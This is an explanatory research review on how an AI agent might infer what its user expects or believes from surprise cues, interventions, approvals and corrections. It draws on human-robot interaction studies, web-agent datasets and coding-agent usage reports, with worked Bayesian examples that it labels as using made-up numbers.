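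Children too seem to rely on changes in expression to infer what someone believed. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children averaging five years old. When a character looked as happy or unhappy about the actual outcome as she had about the expected one, the children could tell what she wanted but did not consistently infer what she believed.

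Wu and colleagues found that when the character had caused the outcome herself, participants' judgments also depended on how probable her action was. Similarly, when a result follows from a user's own instruction, an agent interpreting the user's reaction has to consider both their expression and why they gave that instruction.

### Surprised people rarely look surprised

The classic expression of surprise combines raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments that led adults to expect one thing and then showed them another. Most participants were surprised, judging by their own reports and behaviour, but only 4% to 25% showed any surprised expression. Most of these people only raised their eyebrows, and nobody showed all three parts of the expression.

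These results were the same when the surprise was more intense, when the event was longer or more complex, and when the experimenter was in the room. Electrodes on the face detected few brow movements that observers had missed. In one of the studies, the muscle that raises the brows became less active in most participants. In a later review, Reisenzein (2013) concluded that weak emotions and suppressed expressions don't seem to explain the mismatch between what people feel and what their faces show.

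A neutral face is therefore very weak evidence that the agent did what the user expected. Suppose that 2% of people who aren't surprised raise their eyebrows anyway (a made-up figure). A neutral face then multiplies the odds that the user is surprised by 0.77 to 0.98, depending on where in the 4% to 25% range the true rate falls. Raised eyebrows would multiply them by 2 to 12.5, but people also raise their eyebrows to greet someone or stress a word, so the real multiplier could be lower.

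Intuition is a poor guide to how visibly people show surprise. Schützwohl and Reisenzein note that most participants in these experiments believed they had shown strong surprise. An agent's designer could easily make the same mistake and expect a camera to detect surprise far more often than it will.

Surprise can show in behaviour and speech as well as in the face. According to *Surprise* (Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, 2012), surprised people may interrupt what they are doing, turn towards the event, search for an explanation, question others, exclaim "Oh!" or say that they are surprised.

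### Detecting a robot's mistakes from its user's reactions

Robotics researchers have tried to combine several of these signs. In the ERR@HRI challenges, teams build programs that detect a robot's errors from the behaviour of people who use or watch it. For the first challenge, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, 2024) provided data from 23 employees who did wellbeing exercises with a robot coach over four weeks. The data described facial movements, voice and posture across 89 sessions, totalling 700 minutes. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the user looked awkward, for instance confused or distressed.

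The table gives macro F1 scores on the test data. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting that something is wrong and one for detecting that nothing is wrong. A perfect program scores 1. The last column shows the score of a program that always answers "nothing wrong".

| What the program has to detect | Share of test time | Organisers' baseline | Best score of Janssens and colleagues | Pramanick and Rossi | Always "nothing wrong" |
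|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mistake | 17% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| User awkwardness | 23% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Either of these | 34% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The two teams in the table entered several neural networks and a random forest (a program that combines many decision trees). Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024) found in *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* that some of their models reached high accuracy by almost never reporting a problem. Pramanick and Rossi (2024), whose entry came third, warn in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024* that accuracy is misleading when problems are rare. Their entry's accuracy for robot mistakes was 0.82, while a program that never reported a mistake would get 0.83.

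The winning entry, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, relied heavily on data about who spoke when, while data about posture made its predictions worse. Interruptions and missing replies count as robot mistakes and are visible in the timing of the conversation, so the program may have detected some mistakes without needing the user's reaction. Detecting mistakes this way is useful for repairing a conversation but shows little about whether the user expected something else.

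The second challenge came closer to measuring failed expectations. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 16 hours of conversations in which 42 people did tasks such as planning a day trip to Edinburgh with either a social robot or a voice assistant, both based on language models. It distinguished 414 errors "from the system perspective", where the robot departed from its design, from 224 "from the user perspective", where it departed from what the user expected. Because expectations can't be observed directly, annotators marked a user-perspective error wherever a user interrupted to correct the robot. This method would miss users who were surprised but let the robot carry on.

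The organisers' baseline used a random forest on features of the face, head, voice and transcribed speech. It detected 39.5% of the system errors with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the user-perspective errors with 97 false alarms. The paper gives two different F1 scores for the latter, 0.13 and 0.29. The lower score fits the other figures, which are consistent with 9 detected errors out of 31. If so, only 9 of the 106 alarms were correct. The baseline was 97% accurate when scored on short windows of time, but only about 3% of the windows contained such an error. Cao and colleagues adjusted the alarm threshold after seeing the test results, which probably inflated the baseline's scores. Two teams outperformed it.

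*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) replaced processed features with raw webcam video of 45 people watching 40 videos in which a robot or a person fails at something and 6 in which nothing goes wrong. The baseline model used the viewer's face to predict which kind of video was playing. Its balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds equal weight, was 0.504, and guessing would give 0.5. All three teams that submitted valid models beat the baseline on at least one task.

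Detectors tend to do better when they have been trained on data from the same person. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), models trained separately for each of 26 people detected errors from their faces with an average accuracy of 93.5%. Some of that accuracy may come from changes over time rather than reactions to errors. To number successive errors, the researchers labelled all frames before the first error as "no error" and later frames by how many errors had occurred. If the yes-or-no labels used for detection also followed the order of events, a model could score well by learning how someone's face changes during a session.

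In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used small infrared cameras on a neckband to film 25 people from below the chin while they watched similar videos. Their detector outperformed methods based on ordinary video, and it too worked especially well on new data from people it was trained on. To train such a detector for one user, an agent would need examples of that user's reactions to known errors. The agent might also have to retrain the detector, because Pramanick and Rossi cite evidence that people become less expressive the longer they interact with a robot.

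### Brain signals

An error-related potential is a change in the brain's electrical activity that occurs when a person notices an error, including an unexpected action by someone or something else. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. In *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, Fava, Villani and Sabattini see these signals as a way for robots to learn about a user's expectations without asking.

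In the experiment in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), the expectation is known in advance because a robot announces which object it will choose, for example a hammer, before pointing. If it points at something else, the researchers expect an error-related potential. They marked the start of both the arm movement and the pointing gesture in the recording, because the arm's direction can make a person suspect an error before the gesture confirms it. An agent could copy this design by saying what it will do next. A user who reads "I'll now look up public fares" has a fairly definite expectation, so if the agent then did something else, it would know which expectation had failed.

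Error-related potentials are difficult to detect in time to act on them. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes a closed-loop study in which people watched a robot choose between two objects. Whenever a program detected an error-related potential, the robot switched to the other object. Detection was around chance level during the task, but above chance on average when the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards.

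The same study also considered what happens when the detector is wrong. The robot then changes a correct choice to an incorrect one, and the watching person's brain responds to this second error. A travel agent could have a similar problem if it mistook a neutral face for surprise and apologised for a booking the user was happy with. The apology would surprise the user, and the agent might take that reaction as confirmation that the booking was wrong.

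The gap between live and later analysis also appeared in the *IntEr-HRI Competition*, where teams had to detect when an assistive device made errors that people could feel through touch. Live detection was more than 10% worse in both balanced accuracy and computation time. Fava and colleagues report that their method, which describes each EEG signal by a wide set of features, is more accurate and efficient than traditional ones. However, EEG requires electrodes, which few people would wear for a task like booking a flight.

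### Surprise in text

Most users of a chat agent communicate with it only through text. Text has an advantage over faces and brain signals because it can include what the user expected. "Oh" shows only that something was unexpected, but "Oh, I thought the company paid for this" also shows what the user expected instead. The longer message favours the first of the four beliefs about the card request, that the agent could open the company account.

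Typing is also voluntary, so a user can be astonished and write only "ok". "Wow, thanks!" may just be polite, and "Great, two stops" may be sarcastic. Cao and colleagues' data include transcribed speech, which could help researchers find out how much words contribute. The scores above don't show this, because the baseline combined the transcripts with the face and voice.

A program that detects frustration would not necessarily detect surprise. People get frustrated when they can't have what they want, even if they expected not to get it. Someone who asks for the company rate a third time and writes "still no?" is frustrated, but by then they probably expected the agent to fail. An agent that interpreted the message as surprise would raise the probability that the user believes it has access, when the user has likely just given up that belief. As with the reactions that Wu and colleagues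 studied, the user's wish is easier to recognise than their belief.

### Surprised by what?

Even a perfect detector of surprise would not identify what surprised the user. Suppose the travel agent shows the \$280 fare and the user writes "Seriously?" The user may have expected the agent to get the company rate, may not have known that a strike had pushed up prices, or may have just noticed that they entered the wrong week. Only the first explanation involves a mistaken belief about the agent.

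Detectors trained on failure videos don't learn to make this distinction. *ERR@HRI 3.0* and *Why the face?* use videos of failures by both people and robots, and both studies treat any failure as the target. Such a detector could learn to recognize that the viewer saw something go wrong, but not who was to blame.

The agent can narrow down the cause of a user's surprise by showing information in stages. If it shows the fare, the number of stops and the request for a card together, an "Oh" could refer to any of them. If it shows the fare first and asks for the card a moment later, the timing of the "Oh" suggests which one the user reacted to. The user's next action can also help, since someone who goes back to change the dates was probably surprised by their own mistake.

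Users who expect an agent to fail won't be surprised when it does, even if they are wrong about the reason. If the agent reports that it can't open the company account and the user stays calm, the user may know that the agent lacks a login, or may falsely believe that the company has forbidden the agent to use the account. Both beliefs predict the failure, so the user's calm is evidence for each of them and doesn't show which one the user holds.

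Success can surprise a user too. "Oh, it worked!" suggests that they thought the agent was less capable than it is. A program trained to recognise reactions to errors may miss this surprise or wrongly report an error.

The second task in *ERR@HRI 3.0* tested whether people's faces show what they expect before anything happens. Twenty-nine people watched videos of robots or humans, each cut off before the outcome, and predicted whether things would end well. A program then had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of webcam video. Given one clip of someone who expected a bad ending and one of someone who expected a good ending, the baseline program would correctly identify which was which about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Faces may contain more information than this baseline could extract, but so far they are weak evidence of what people expect.

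### How far an alarm moves the estimate

An agent that uses a detector has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty: the detector may be wrong about whether the user is surprised, and a surprised user may not hold the belief in question. Let $p_m$ be the probability that a user with mental model $m$ is surprised. The hit rate $h$ is the probability of an alarm if the user is surprised, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability of one if they aren't. Then

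$$P(\text{alarm} \mid m) = h\,p_m + f\,(1 - p_m)$$

In the card request example, a user who thinks the agent can open the company account might be surprised by the request with probability 0.8. A user who thinks it can't might be surprised with probability 0.2, perhaps because they expected to pay later or have just noticed the price. If the detector has a hit rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the probability of an alarm is 0.34 for the first user and 0.16 for the second. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so an alarm raises the probability that the user thinks the agent can open the account from 0.50 to 0.68. The table compares this detector with a perfect one and with one that uses only the user's face. All the rates are made up.

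| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | "Thinks it can" after an alarm | "Thinks it can" after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Several signals | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Face only | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The agent learns much less from an imperfect detector's silence than from its alarms. If the face-only detector stays silent, the estimate barely changes, whereas knowing that the user wasn't surprised would lower it to 0.20. One alarm can multiply the odds of a belief by at most the ratio of the detector's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. This limit is 4 for the middle detector, and an alarm reaches it only if everyone with that belief is surprised and nobody with the other belief is.

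The reliability of an alarm also depends on how often users are surprised while the detector is running. In the card example, the user has a 50% chance of being surprised, so an alarm from the middle detector has a 0.80 probability of being correct. If the same detector ran throughout a conversation in which users were surprised 3% of the time, that probability would be only 0.11. The agent should therefore pay most attention to alarms in the seconds after it does something that its candidate models predict differently.

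The agent should also count each reaction only once. Cao and colleagues' baseline examined three-second windows that started every half second, so a three-second reaction would overlap with about a dozen of them. If the agent treated a dozen alarms as separate evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.1, a single "Oh" would turn even odds into thousands to one.

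## What do interventions, and their absence, say about what the user expects?

A user who thinks the agent is about to make a mistake can stop it or take over before anything surprising happens, so whether they intervene depends partly on what they expect the agent to do next. At most steps, users let the agent carry on. If the agent can also learn from these steps, it has far more evidence than interventions alone provide.

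### When stepping in is worth the effort

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) trains robots from human interventions, using a formula for when people intervene. In the paper's example, a household robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person watching will probably take over because they predict that the robot may break the jar. If the jar were plastic, they would be less likely to take over, although their prediction about the robot would be the same. They are also less likely to take over if doing so is a lot of work.

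Let $a$ be the action the user would take if they took over, $b$ an action the agent might take next, and $m$ the user's mental model of the agent. In the notation used for the choice rule, the formula is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a, m) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \sum_b P(b \mid s, m)\,Q(s,b) - c\Big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of the user's own action. The sum is the value the user expects from the agent's next action, averaged over everything they think it might do. The difference between the two is what the user expects to gain by taking over, and $c$ is the effort of doing so. $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so this is a probit model. The probability of an intervention is one half when the expected gain equals the effort, and it rises towards 1 as the gain grows.

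The agent usually doesn't know which action the user has in mind, so the full model averages over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, m) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a, m)$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ comes from the same exponential rule as before, so the user is noisily rational. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that the user is an expert whose values match the true aims of the task. Without that assumption, the agent would also have to estimate what the user wants, because a user who wants a short journey will stop a booking that suits someone who wants a low fare.

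### Inferring the expectation from what the user does

The formula gives the probability that a user intervenes given what they expect, and Bayes' rule inverts it to infer what they expect from whether they intervene. Suppose the travel agent is about to book a flight. A good booking is worth 2 to the user and a bad one −1, and the user is sure of making a good one if they take over. A doubtful user expects a bad booking with probability 0.8, so they value the agent's next action at −0.4 on average. A trusting user expects a bad booking with probability 0.1, so they value it at 1.7 on average. If the effort of intervening is 1, the doubtful user intervenes with probability $\Phi(2 + 0.4 - 1) = \Phi(1.4) \approx 0.92$, and the trusting user with probability $\Phi(2 - 1.7 - 1) = \Phi(-0.7) \approx 0.24$.

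The table starts from even odds between the two kinds of user and varies the conditions. All the numbers are made up.

| Conditions | Doubtful user intervenes | Trusting user intervenes | Probability of "doubtful" after an intervention | Probability of "doubtful" after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Effort 1 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Effort 3 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
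| Effort 1, bad booking easy to cancel (worth 1) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Effort 1, half of users not watching | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

With an effort of 1, a user who doesn't intervene probably trusts the agent, by about 9 to 1. With an effort of 3, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1 because most doubtful users also accept the risk rather than intervene. An intervention at that level of effort is very strong evidence of doubt, with a likelihood ratio of about 79. If stopping the agent takes no effort, trusting users often do it too, so an intervention is only weak evidence of doubt, while its absence is strong evidence of trust.

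The ratio of 79 depends on the trusting user almost never stopping the agent. If 2% of users stop it at any given step for unrelated reasons, such as a colleague needing the computer, the ratio falls to about 12. Users who aren't watching make the absence of an intervention weaker evidence, but they don't change the ratio for an intervention if doubtful and trusting users are equally likely not to be watching. They may not be equally likely, since people who trust an agent have less reason to watch it.

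This inference requires knowing how much effort it takes the user to intervene. In the table, a doubtful user with an effort of 3 intervenes about as often as a trusting user with an effort of 1 (0.27 against 0.24), so the agent can't tell them apart from the intervention rate alone. Comparing different kinds of step would help. A user who rarely stops the agent during the search but often stops it just before payment probably has a specific doubt about payment, although they may also care more about that step. A user who finds intervening difficult should intervene less at every step.

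Even when the agent knows the effort, it can infer only how good the user expects its next action to be. A user might expect a poor booking because they think the agent can't open the company account (a capability belief) or because they think it ignores journey time (an intent belief). They might also think the agent is nearly always right but fear a rare disaster. A 95% chance of a good booking and a 5% chance of an outcome worth −46 give an expected value of −0.4, the same as for the doubtful user. What the user does after taking over may help to separate these beliefs.

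At an effort of 3, ten steps without an intervention would favour the trusting belief by about 24 to 1 if the user decided separately at each step whether to intervene. But a user who has gone to make coffee misses all ten for the same reason, so the agent shouldn't multiply the ratios as if the steps were independent.

### Whether the user sees the action first

Korkmaz and Bıyık have the human decide before seeing the robot's action, because a robot can't easily show each movement to someone without making it. Many software agents can display a proposed action and wait. The user then knows what the agent is about to do and no longer has to predict it. If $b^*$ is the action on the screen, the formula becomes

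$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a, b^*) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b^*) - c\big)$$

The probability that the user stops a booking no longer depends on their mental model $m$. With an effort of 1, the doubtful and the trusting user both stop a bad booking with probability 0.98 and a good one with probability 0.16. The likelihood ratio between the two users is 1 in either case, so the agent learns whether the user likes the booking but nothing about what they had expected.

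In practice the user's mental model still matters, because they have to predict what the proposed action will lead to. For example, if the user sees that the agent is about to click "Pay" and thinks it has opened the company account, they expect the company to pay and may let it continue. A user who knows it hasn't opened that account will worry that their own card will be charged. An intervention at this point is evidence of what the user believes about the payment, but little evidence of whether they expected the agent to reach the payment page.

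To learn what its user expects, an agent could describe its next step only in general terms, such as "I'll book a flight now", and see whether the user lets it go ahead. For an expensive booking, what the agent learns wouldn't be worth the risk, because the user needs the details to prevent a mistake.

### How well the intervention model works

The robot in *MILE* starts out knowing neither the values $Q$ nor the user's mental model. The exponential rule removes the need for the values, because the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

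$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \ln P(a \mid s) - \ln P(b \mid s)$$

One neural network can therefore learn what an expert would do, while a second learns what the human thinks the robot will do. Training adjusts both networks so that the formula predicts when people intervene. It also adjusts the first network to imitate what people do when they take over. Steps without an intervention are also training data. After training, Korkmaz and Bıyık discard the second network because they want a robot that does the task well.

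The method was tested on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. A program played the human and intervened according to the formula that the learner assumed. After at most 15 episodes per task, the method had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all four. These tests show that the formula is useful for learning when it is correct, but not whether people follow it.

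Real people took part in two further experiments. In one, a person supervised a robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The robot couldn't complete the task with its initial policy. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the comparison methods barely improved.

In the other, 10 people supervised the same task, intervening around 30–40% of the time. The intervention model predicted these interventions more accurately than a neural network trained on earlier ones, and more accurately than always predicting that people wouldn't intervene. It had the advantage of a reasonable starting point, because participants watched the robot make three attempts before each experiment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık used those attempts to give the second network its initial estimate. They began with an open-loop estimate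 of what people would expect, then corrected it from what people did.

However, they never compared the second network with what anyone believed. Participants rated the robot's performance and their own satisfaction, but nobody asked them to predict its next move. In simulation, the researchers could have checked the second network against the simulated human's mental model, which was a separate network, but the published results cover only task success.

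The estimate of what the user expects can be wrong even when it predicts interventions correctly. The formula uses the value of the user's action minus the value expected from the robot minus the effort, so an error in one term can offset an error in another. The researchers set the effort term for each task, and in the simulations they tuned it to keep interventions below 30%. If it is too high, the second network can still match people's behaviour by estimating that they expect worse actions from the robot than they do.

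Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and they leave the effect of inaccurate models to future work. An agent meant to correct its user's false beliefs needs the method to work when the user's model is inaccurate. A fairly simple, direct test would be to mislead some participants about what the robot can do, pause it at random moments, and ask everyone what it will do next.

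### Why people take over from web agents

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents *CowCorpus*, a dataset of people and an agent completing web tasks together. Twenty participants did 20 tasks each, producing 400 trajectories, or records of who did what at each step. Ten of each participant's tasks were standard, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most \$2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time.

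Guo and colleagues used participants' comments and notes to identify three reasons for intervening: the agent had made an error or was repeating itself, it was doing something that didn't fit the user's preferences, or the website was too complicated for the agent, for instance because it had a dropdown menu or a captcha.

These reasons imply different things about what the user believes. When a user takes over because the agent can't operate a dropdown, the intervention suggests that they don't expect the next attempt to go better. Some participants didn't mention which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent about to choose a different one. Stopping it there is mainly evidence of what they want, although a few may have assumed that the agent knew their usual brand. The formula best fits users who stopped the agent in advance to avoid mistakes, especially irreversible ones,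 on tasks that had already gone wrong once.

Users also had consistent habits. Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how much of the work they then did, how late in the task this happened, and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm, told to find four groups, produced these:

| Style | How often they intervene | When | Do they give control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
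| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The groups are based on only 20 people, so the boundaries between them may shift in a larger sample. Still, an agent should judge an intervention against the user's own habits. If a hands-off user stops the agent, something unusual has probably happened, while a hands-on user may stop it several times in one task. Giving control back suggests that the user expects the agent to manage the next steps. Takeover users may have concluded that the agent can't finish the task, or they may just prefer to do the last step themselves.

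The dataset's figures on how common interventions are are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues count 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by humans, or 35% of the total. But their averages per task, multiplied by 200 tasks of each kind, give about 2,640 agent steps and only 500 human steps, or 16%. An agent's designer should check the data before using either percentage as a base rate.

Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, and report that this improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4 percentage points from a very low starting point. Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, largely because the untrained version predicted an intervention at nearly every step. A program that never predicts an intervention would also score 85.3%, but it would miss all 37 interventions in the test data, while the trained model correctly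 predicted 8 of them and raised 8 false alarms.

The models receive the task so far, the current web page and the proposed action, and they output only whether the user will intervene. They have no variable for what the user believes, and Guo and colleagues didn't ask users about their beliefs. To estimate beliefs with such a model, an agent would need separate predictions for users with different beliefs. Although a style isn't a belief, the researchers took a small step in this direction by training a separate model for each style except hands-off.

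In a follow-up, an agent used these predictions to decide when to ask the user for input. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier participants had rated the original agent. Only four people had used both agents and nobody was randomly assigned to one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Users will also intervene less often on their own if an agent asks at the right moments, so the agent gets direct answers about what to do but loses some evidence of what they expected it to do unprompted.

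### Interruptions and experience

An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user distrusts the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it more often than newer users did, even though they also gave it more freedom. People with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Newer users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

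Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a user who starts to interrupt more may well trust the agent more than before, and an agent that treated each interruption as a loss of trust would lower its estimate of the user's trust when it should raise it.

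There are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. People who found the agent frustrating may also have stopped using it before 750 sessions, so the two groups may differ in more than experience. Longer turns also offer more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from someone with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but if experienced users' turns are also twice as long, their interruption rate per action is about the same as new users'.

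Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled in the same period, so staff had fewer mistakes to interrupt. An agent that has recently improved can't attribute a fall in interventions to its user's beliefs alone.

The reasons people interrupt also vary. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they needed. Users in at least the last three groups, 19% of the total, may not have expected the agent to do anything wrong. People interrupt about 5–9% of turns, so these groups account for only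 1–2% of turns, but the agent should still allow for such interruptions in its likelihoods.

### When a user who says nothing isn't satisfied

Users who let an agent finish often object afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

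The median turn in this dataset lasted about 20 seconds, so it makes sense for users to wait for the result instead of interrupting. A user who expects a mistake can let it happen and then ask for a change, so the agent shouldn't treat an uninterrupted turn as a sign that the user expected it to go well. It should wait for the next message before updating much. The exact rates may not carry over to other users, because the developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly and a language model labelled the messages, but the gap is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

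*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents in use and reports that users can't easily steer or stop five of them after sending a request. In the formula, the effort of intervening is then so high that doubtful and trusting users behave alike, so the absence of an intervention is no evidence of what they expect.

Approving an action takes only a click, so it can be weak evidence of what the user expects. The coding agent in *Hedwig* (2026) treats a high approval rate as a sign that the user wants fewer check-ins. In a test with scripted users, one who approved 95% of requests no longer had to approve plans for low-risk changes. The agent may be right about what such a user wants, but the reason could be that they think it is reliable, dislike being asked, or have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for asking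 users less often, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. These users evidently don't approve everything, so their approval of routine commands may be mostly habit.

Suppose that doubtful users reject 6% of permission requests and trusting users reject 1%. A rejection then multiplies the odds that the user is doubtful by 6, but an approval multiplies the odds that the user is trusting by only 1.05. An agent would need about 35 approvals to cancel out one rejection, even if the user actually considered each request.

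Some users who don't intervene have given up. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices ended in failure without any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A novice who leaves may have concluded that the agent can't do the task, when a clearer instruction would have been enough. The agent gets no correction or complaint, and it can't find out what the user now believes unless it can recognise them in a later session.

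## What does a correction leave undecided?

A correction shows what the user prefers, which the agent would have to guess if the user only stopped it. But it usually doesn't show why the user prefers it. Suppose the travel agent proposes the \$280 flight with two stops, and the user replaces it with a direct flight that leaves later and costs \$420. At least six explanations are plausible.

| Why the user changed the flight | What they believe about the agent | What the agent should do |
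|---|---|---|
| They think it had the wrong aim | It cares only about price | Give journey time more weight on later trips |
| They think it had the right aim but lacked information | It doesn't know when their meeting ends | Use the meeting time, and keep ranking flights as before |
| They think it couldn't do better | It can't find direct flights | Say that it can |
| They have changed their mind | Nothing new | Follow the new request and leave the estimate alone |
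| They are teaching it for next time | It learns from corrections | Say whether it will remember this one |
| They are mistaken | Perhaps that it will get the company rate on the direct flight | Point out the mistake before paying |

Some of these beliefs are true. The agent in this example does look only for the lowest price, so a user who thinks so already understands its aim and doesn't need it explained. A user who thinks the agent can't find direct flights is wrong, and will probably keep choosing them by hand until the agent mentions that it can find them.

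A user who makes a mistaken correction may wrongly believe that the agent can book the direct flight at the company rate, or may simply have misread the departure date, which isn't a mistake about the agent. A correction can also have more than one explanation. For example, a user may think that the agent cares only about price and also hope that it will learn from the correction.

If the user only wanted the direct flight because of a meeting, an agent that concludes it had the wrong aim will start proposing \$420 flights to someone who normally wants cheap ones. If the user generally prefers direct flights and the agent treats the correction as a one-off, the user will have to repeat it on every trip.

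### Corrections that leave the odds unchanged

Suppose a user would change the flight with probability 0.7 if they thought the agent had the wrong aim, and with the same probability if they thought it lacked information. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is $0.7/0.7 = 1$, so the correction leaves even odds even. If a satisfied user would change the flight with a probability of only 0.02, the correction multiplies the odds of each explanation relative to satisfaction by $0.7/0.02 = 35$. The agent can therefore be nearly certain that the user objected to something without learning which of the two explanations is right.

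A remark can settle what the correction doesn't. The table starts from even odds, and all the numbers are made up.

| What the user does | Likelihood if "wrong aim" | Likelihood if "missing information" | New probability of "missing information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the flight | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Then adds "my meeting ends at noon" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Then doesn't add it | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

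The 0.80 depends on having only two explanations. A third is that the meeting has just moved and the user has changed their mind. If that was initially as likely as each of the other two, and such a user would behave just like one who thinks the agent lacked information, the probability of "missing information" is only 0.44. Adding the word "now", as in "my meeting now ends at noon", would help the agent more than a second correction of the same kind.

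### Different wants, different beliefs, same choice

Some corrections are ambiguous because users who want different things can make the same correction if their beliefs also differ. A user who wants a short journey chooses the direct flight expecting to pay \$420, while a user who wants the lowest price chooses it because they think the agent will get a company rate of \$250.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes everything that makes people choose badly, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The person's policy $\pi$ is what they would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain the person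 if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that satisfies this equation. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Someone who always books cheap flights could, as far as their behaviour shows, prefer expensive ones and be very bad at getting them. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the result holds even when the observer already knows the entire policy.

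An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- the person wants nothing, and the planner just produces their behaviour;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it;
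- the person wants to do anything else, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations needs only a few instructions beyond the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. They can't prove this, because nobody has formally defined a realistic explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives another explanation of about the same length, so choosing the simplest explanation can't show whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

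Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example involves beliefs directly. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She might be calling because she wants the money and expects to win, judging by the cards, or because she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and expects to lose, judging by his confidence. In practice, an observer could find out which by watching her when she knows Bob's cards. But they point out that drawing that conclusion already requires assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions.

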